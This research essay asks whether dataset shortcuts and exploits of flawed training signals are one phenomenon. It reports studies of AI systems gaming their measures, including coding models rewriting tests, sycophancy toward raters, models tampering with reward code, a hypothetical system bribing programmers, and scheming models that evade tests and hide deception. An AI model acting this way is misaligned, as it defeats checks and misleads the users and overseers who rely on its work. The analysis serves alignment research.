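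Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They call a model that gives the second kind of answer a human simulator. A human simulator and a truthful model give the same answer on every question that the auditors judge correctly. Where the auditors are wrong, the labels favor the simulator. More labels from the same auditors won't favor the truthful model unless the auditors learn to detect forgeries.

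A simplicity prior could still favor the truthful strategy if the simulator took many more bits to describe, but it is unclear whether it would. To report the truth, the model has to connect what it has worked out to the words in the question. This is easy if it represents invoices and suppliers much as people do, but could be hard if it represents the world very differently. Burns and colleagues cite John Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) as support for the easier case. In their summary, Wentworth hypothesizes that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit. The truthful strategy might then need only a short description, because the model would already have the right concept.

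But the same pretraining may give the model a good concept of what an auditor would believe. Either strategy would then amount to choosing a concept the model already has, and the difference in description length might be small. Suppose the simulator takes 50 more bits to describe, and the auditors are wrong in 2% of cases. If the simulator predicts their ratings perfectly, it becomes the shorter overall description after about 350 ratings, of which only about seven are wrong.

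Whether simplicity bias favors loopholes also depends on what we mean by simple. In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Davis describes a 2015 essay by Christiano, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, that compares two systems for labeling videos. One predicts the label a person would choose, and the other interprets the video roughly as a person's brain does. A video showing the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple" might get the label "apple" from the first system but not the second. According to Davis, Christiano expects a search for short programs to find the first system and one for small circuits to find the second.

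The difference probably arises because a program can do more computation without becoming longer, while a circuit needs separate parts for each calculation. A short program can run long enough to work through everything that influences a person's answer. A circuit that predicts the person has to work out what is in the video and also how the person would react to an offer of money. A real network is limited in how much it can compute for each answer, so the comparison with circuits is somewhat reassuring. But training starts from whatever pretraining has built, which may include the parts needed to predict people.

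Davis thinks the outcome depends on details such as pretraining and when training stops, and can't be settled by imagining a perfect learner. He also thinks current language models look more like the second system. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that people easily work out that a bribe can change someone's answer, so a learner whose sense of simplicity resembled ours would too.

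The weak-to-strong experiments give each side some support. Students often reached their best accuracy before they had finished learning the supervisor's errors, so the details of training matter. But they switched to predicting the supervisor when that was easy enough, and nobody knows how easily a model that has read most of what people write will predict human raters.

### Long answers and agreeable answers

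Developers who train assistants on human preferences worry about two systematic errors. Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and training strengthens it if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

Preferences for longer answers and for more flattering ones both follow short rules. Burns and colleagues tested close analogues of each. In one experiment, the labels were wrong on the longest questions, and students learned these errors unusually fast. In another, the prompts included the supervisor's opinion, and students almost always followed it. These tests exaggerate the problem, because real raters don't always choose the longer or more flattering answer. They show that a model can easily learn such rules, but not how strongly a model would learn them from people's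 actual preferences.

Real preferences are also harder to correct than artificial labels. A longer answer may be better because it covers more of the question, so a reward model shouldn't ignore length entirely. It would have to distinguish useful detail from padding, which takes more understanding than counting words. Favoring the longer answer is often right, much like judging by the background in Waterbirds.

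Using more raters removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share. If some users are conservative and others liberal, a model that always gives conservative answers will please only some of them, while one that agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed can please both groups. Agreeing with the user is still a short rule, and averaging over thousands of raters would reinforce it.

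The ChatGPT task in Burns and colleagues' study can't reveal these errors because the researchers treated people's preferences as the correct labels. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned those people's biases as well. The 10% figure measures how well the large model predicted human ratings despite a small model's mistakes, not whether the ratings were right.

A reward model can also introduce its own mistakes. In a 2020 experiment that Davis cites in the discussion, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. As they loosened a limit on how far each model could move from its starting point, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's ratings of the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Some of the worst summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the reward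 model apparently scored highly. This error in the learned copy of the raters' preferences could occur even if no human rater liked such text. Davis used the result to argue that keeping a model close to its pretrained behavior prevents some exploits. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky had disputed this, arguing that pretraining would if anything make raters easier to exploit. Staying close seems to have helped with the summaries, but a model could become somewhat more flattering without moving far from ordinary human writing.

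In a 2017 experiment with a robot hand, the error did come from the raters. People watched video of the robot trying to grasp a ball and judged its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. The raters' mistake was systematic because it followed from the camera angle. The robot only had to repeat the movements that had earned high scores, without needing to know that anyone was watching.

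On whether raters' errors lead to extreme exploits, Davis asks why GPT-4 doesn't threaten or bribe its raters, since it can think of the idea. The commenter answers that threats and bribes wouldn't work, because raters know the model can neither hurt nor pay them, and that tricks to make an answer look better are more effective. Davis offers another explanation, which is that this kind of training strengthens behavior that earned reward in the past and doesn't make the model search for the best possible way to get more.

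Both explanations could be true, and neither requires simplicity bias to protect the raters. If an elaborate exploit brings no extra reward, any learner should avoid it. Showing that simplicity bias protects raters would require evidence from cases where modeling or manipulating a rater would increase the reward. The commenter says he has heard from people who train assistants that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more, the opposite of what Burns and colleagues found with small models as supervisors. He gives no measurements, so his report doesn't outweigh their experiments. But their finding that larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less doesn't refute him, because none of the supervisors was a person whose habits the students had learned about in pretraining.

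## Whether dataset shortcuts and exploits of a training signal are the same phenomenon

Most experiments on simplicity bias use correct labels, while the worry about loopholes concerns ratings and rewards that are sometimes wrong. If shortcuts and exploits are the same phenomenon, we can learn something about how an AI system will treat a careless rater by studying a network that classifies birds by their backgrounds, but we may learn very little if they are different.

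### The case for sameness

In both cases, a learner meets the measured criterion by an easier route than the one intended. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning, and they find the same pattern in animals and students. They describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, despite their poor color vision, but were actually smelling the paint. They also describe a student who learns a history book by rote and does better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who tried to understand the subject.

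Papers on reward hacking often borrow the word "shortcut". Wu and Tang use it to describe their coding models' behavior. They say the models went back to rewriting tests partly because it was an easier way to earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues compare agents that pursue the wrong goal to classifiers that use unreliable features.

These similarities may have a common cause. Geirhos and colleagues mention the principle of least effort from linguistics, which holds that speakers tend to save effort, for example by saying "plane" instead of "airplane". What is easy for a speaker depends on anatomy and experience, much as what is easy for a network depends on its design and training data.

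But the rats and the student need different remedies. The experimenters had rewarded the right choices all along, and when they controlled for smell, the rats' apparent color vision disappeared. The exam rewarded memorizing, and adding more multiple-choice questions of the same kind would not have changed that. Geirhos and colleagues cite research suggesting that essay questions discourage rote learning, but switching to essays changes what the exam rewards.

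### A test that separates them

Imagine a learner that fits the training signal perfectly, on every case the signal covers and not just on the training examples. The signal covers a case if the same labelers, raters or reward program would give a verdict on it when asked. Would this learner have the intended solution? (We can ignore idiosyncratic errors, because no rule could predict them.)

A model that perfectly satisfied its training signal would avoid a dataset shortcut but would still exploit a flawed signal. The people who labeled Waterbirds would call a gull a waterbird even in a bamboo forest, so a network that always matched their labels would have to recognize birds. The trained network relied on the background because few of its training images showed a bird against a mismatched one. But a model that always earned a hurried rater's highest marks would pad its answers and invent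 references, because the rater prefers such answers to honest ones.

*Goal Misgeneralization* makes nearly the same distinction, between underspecified and incorrect feedback. It distinguishes what the designers want, the objective they train on (the "blueprint") and how the finished system behaves. An exploit comes from a gap between what the designers want and the blueprint, and a shortcut comes from a gap between the blueprint and the behavior. Many AI safety researchers call these problems outer and inner misalignment, respectively. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, also divides the sources of misalignment into incorrect and underspecified specifications.

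### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea of an incorrect signal exact. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Let J_proxy measure this with the reward used in training and J_true with a reward that captures what the designers want. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

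J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the training score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the reward still ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

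That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The training reward is higher for the first robot (0.5 versus 0), but the owner values the second more (1 versus 0.5). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when every random policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

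The reason is that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless the two rewards weight these frequencies in the same proportions, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. Such changes remain possible even among policies that score close to the maximum in training.

So almost every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, which makes the definition a poor guide to which rewards a system will exploit. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is arguably too strict, since it counts even policies that training is very unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. They suggest weighting policies by how likely training is to encounter them. Simplicity bias would affect those weights, because it affects which policies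 training reaches.

The CoinRun agent did not exploit its training signal in this way. Its training reward was exactly what its designers wanted, so the training and intended rewards had to rank all policies in the same order.

### What the difference changes

| | Shortcut | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Helps if it includes enough cases where the cue is wrong | Doesn't help, and strengthens the exploit if the errors are systematic |
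| A more capable learner | May find the intended solution more easily, but can do more harm if it doesn't | May find more of the evaluator's errors |
| Remedy | Add cases where the cue and the label disagree | Correct the labels, ratings or rewards |
| Simplicity bias | Favors the shortcut if the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature | Favors exploits that save work and may oppose those that add work |

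More data often fails to remove dataset shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues note that larger datasets usually contain the same coincidences as smaller ones, such as cows standing on grass. But someone can collect correctly labeled counterexamples, such as photographs of cows on beaches, whereas new photographs or questions can't correct an error that every rater makes, because the raters will make it on the new examples as well.

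The effect of capability is less clear. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though the reward was correct and the agent could observe its penalties. A less capable agent would have lost less. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about a system that plans using its own estimate of reward. If that estimate is systematically wrong, a better model of the world helps the system pursue the wrong goal.

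*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that a system could keep track of all the rules that fit its training data and ask a person whenever the rules give different answers, though it warns that this might make the system too cautious. This would help with a shortcut, because a person shown a waterbird in a forest would give the right answer. It could fail with an exploit, because the person might be the rater whose mistake caused the problem.

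### Borderline cases

The patient numbers in the 2008 breast cancer competition are a shortcut by this test, because the labels correctly identified which patients had cancer. A model that matched such labels for every future patient would make correct diagnoses. But the entrants were also competing for a score, and they could raise it by using a leak that would be useless in a clinic. If you treat the score as the signal, using the patient numbers was an exploit.

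A coding agent that copies a leaked fix shows why the test should be whether every perfect fit is the intended solution, rather than whether one is. An agent that solved every task honestly would pass all the coding tests. Copying also passes them without being what the designers intended, so it is an exploit. If honest work sometimes fails, copying also meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because an agent that always copies then scores higher than one that does what the designers wanted.

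The CoinRun agent learned a shortcut, because an agent that earned the reward on every possible level would have to go to the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise treats CoinRun's goal as correctly specified. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder to classify. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals. Texture raises the same problem. ImageNet's labels are correct for ordinary photographs but don't determine how to classify a cat with an elephant's skin, so relying on texture may be a shortcut but isn't an exploit.

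A model that gives long answers could have learned either a dataset shortcut or an exploit of the training signal. It is an exploit if the rater prefers length, and a shortcut if the rater judges well but the good answers in the training data happened to be long. You could find out which by showing the rater a short, good answer and a long, padded one. More comparisons of that kind should correct the model if the rater chooses the short answer, but would make the problem worse if the rater chooses the padded one.

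A shortcut can also become an exploit when one trained system supplies the reward for another. Suppose a reward model trained on the careful rater's choices learns to count words. That is a shortcut, because the rater's choices were right. If that reward model is then used to train an assistant, and the assistant learns to pad its answers, the padding is an exploit. This is probably the strongest reason to expect evidence about shortcuts to apply to exploits, since reward models are trained on data and can learn spurious cues like any other network.

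Geirhos and colleagues' examples of shortcuts include a hiring tool that Amazon trained on earlier human decisions. The tool favored men, and removing applicants' names didn't solve the problem because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. If the earlier decisions were biased against women, a tool that fit them perfectly would reproduce the bias, so by this test the tool was an exploit. Adding more decisions by the same people wouldn't have corrected the bias.

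Sometimes the answer depends on what the designers want. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) discusses language models that reach correct conclusions about cause and effect through bad reasoning. Suppose a model predicts storms from a falling barometer and believes that the barometer causes them. A reward for correct forecasts can't reveal the mistake, because the forecasts are right. If the designers only want forecasts, the model's belief is a shortcut that does no harm until someone asks what would happen if they moved the needle by hand. If they also want sound explanations, the reward itself is flawed, because it ignores the model's false explanation.

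Chang and Geng argue that such rewards strengthen the bad reasoning, but they didn't train language models to test this. Instead, they tried to correct models that were already trained. Feedback about the outcome alone corrected 31.4% of the cases where GPT-4 Turbo had reasoned wrongly, while criticism of its causal reasoning corrected 90.5%.

### What counts as the signal

The test assumes that you can separate the signal from the data. The forum post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* challenges this, claiming that if training successfully optimizes its objective, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is a fault in the objective. On this view, the signal in CoinRun was the reward on levels where the coin was always at the right. Going right fits that signal perfectly, so it would be an exploit.

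The disagreement is partly about words, since describing the agent this way changes nothing about it. But separating data from reward is more useful for deciding what to repair. Moving the coin improved the agent's behavior without any change to the reward.

Even when people agree on a definition, they often lack the facts to apply it. *Pop quiz*, another forum post, reports the results of giving two descriptions of a failure to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. Most classified the first as outer misalignment and almost all classified the second as inner misalignment, although the second only added information to the first. The post concludes that sorting failures this way is misguided.

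InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Without the ratings used to train it, we can't say whether this was a shortcut or an exploit. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that the model may have seen mostly harmless questions in training, where an informative answer was always right. That would make the advice a shortcut. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded such advice, which would make it an exploit. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters disagreed with each other about such answers.

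### Cheap and extreme exploits

Shortcuts usually let a network do less than its designers asked. Low-effort exploits do the same, since writing an empty test takes less work than writing a correct program. An extreme exploit takes more work, because the model also has to predict how its evaluator will react. If simplicity bias favors doing less, it may make low-effort exploits more likely and extreme ones less likely.

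Wu and Tang's measurements of their models' internal signals are consistent with this. They looked for directions that represent shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being checked by an automated evaluator. Scores on the evaluator-awareness direction followed the exploit less closely and less consistently than scores on the shortcut direction. The models apparently didn't need much awareness of the evaluator to cheat. But these were small models with permission to rewrite their own tests, so the result is weak evidence about a model that could succeed only by understanding its evaluator.

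A simple exploit also reduces how much a learner can gain from an extreme one, such as simulating the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator is wrong in 2% of cases and a short rule predicts 95% of those mistakes. A simulation of the evaluator could then improve predictions only for the remaining 0.1% of cases, which saves about 0.011 bits per rating. If the simulation takes 20,000 bits to describe, a learner that minimizes description length would need about 1.75 million ratings before adopting it.

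### When the model already understands its evaluator

If Steven Byrnes is right that a capable model can reuse what it knows about people, the simulation in the last example might need only 200 extra bits. It would then become worthwhile after about 17,500 ratings, which a company could easily collect. Simplicity's protection against extreme exploits could therefore become very weak, though this doesn't show that simplicity favors them.

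A simple goal can also lead to complicated behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical AI system that writes code for human programmers, who choose whether to merge its changes into their software. The system learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, and at first the best way to get them is to write good code. Once it becomes capable enough, it hacks into banks and uses the money to bribe the programmers. Although the paper calls this story quite implausible, the point about simplicity doesn't depend on the details. Simplicity bias affects what training builds into the network, but it needn't limit the plans the network can later work out from a simple goal.

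The story also shows that a signal's safety can depend on the learner. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes judging a reward by what would happen if the actual AI maximized it as well as it could. By that standard, the programmers' clicks may be a good reward for a system that can only write code but a bad one for a system that can bribe people. An extreme exploit could therefore become possible without any change to the reward.

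Having the right knowledge may not make a model likely to use an extreme exploit. BERT had learned much about grammar in pretraining but still used crude word overlap to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Pretraining can also make the intended task easier, and reinforcement learning can reward an exploit only if the model tries it. If an easy exploit already gets full reward, a harder one can't increase the reward.

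Some evidence points the other way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how Carson Denison and colleagues trained models in settings where they could get reward through minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their reward. So learning simple exploits can sometimes lead to more elaborate ones, even though these require extra steps. But the tampering was only occasional, and changing reward code doesn't require modeling a person's beliefs.

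Scheming is hard to classify with the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that a schemer behaves the same in training as a model that does what its designers want, so even correct feedback can't distinguish them. If the evaluators would condemn the later betrayal once they saw it, scheming resembles a shortcut, because the training signal is correct but has never covered the relevant case. But the usual remedy for a shortcut is to add such cases to training, and a schemer that recognizes them as tests will behave well on them.

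*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests examining a model's internal computations as well as its behavior. A deceptive model must in some sense represent that its designers wouldn't want what it is doing, and training could penalize that. The paper warns that training might then produce a model that also hides its deception from the tools used to examine it.
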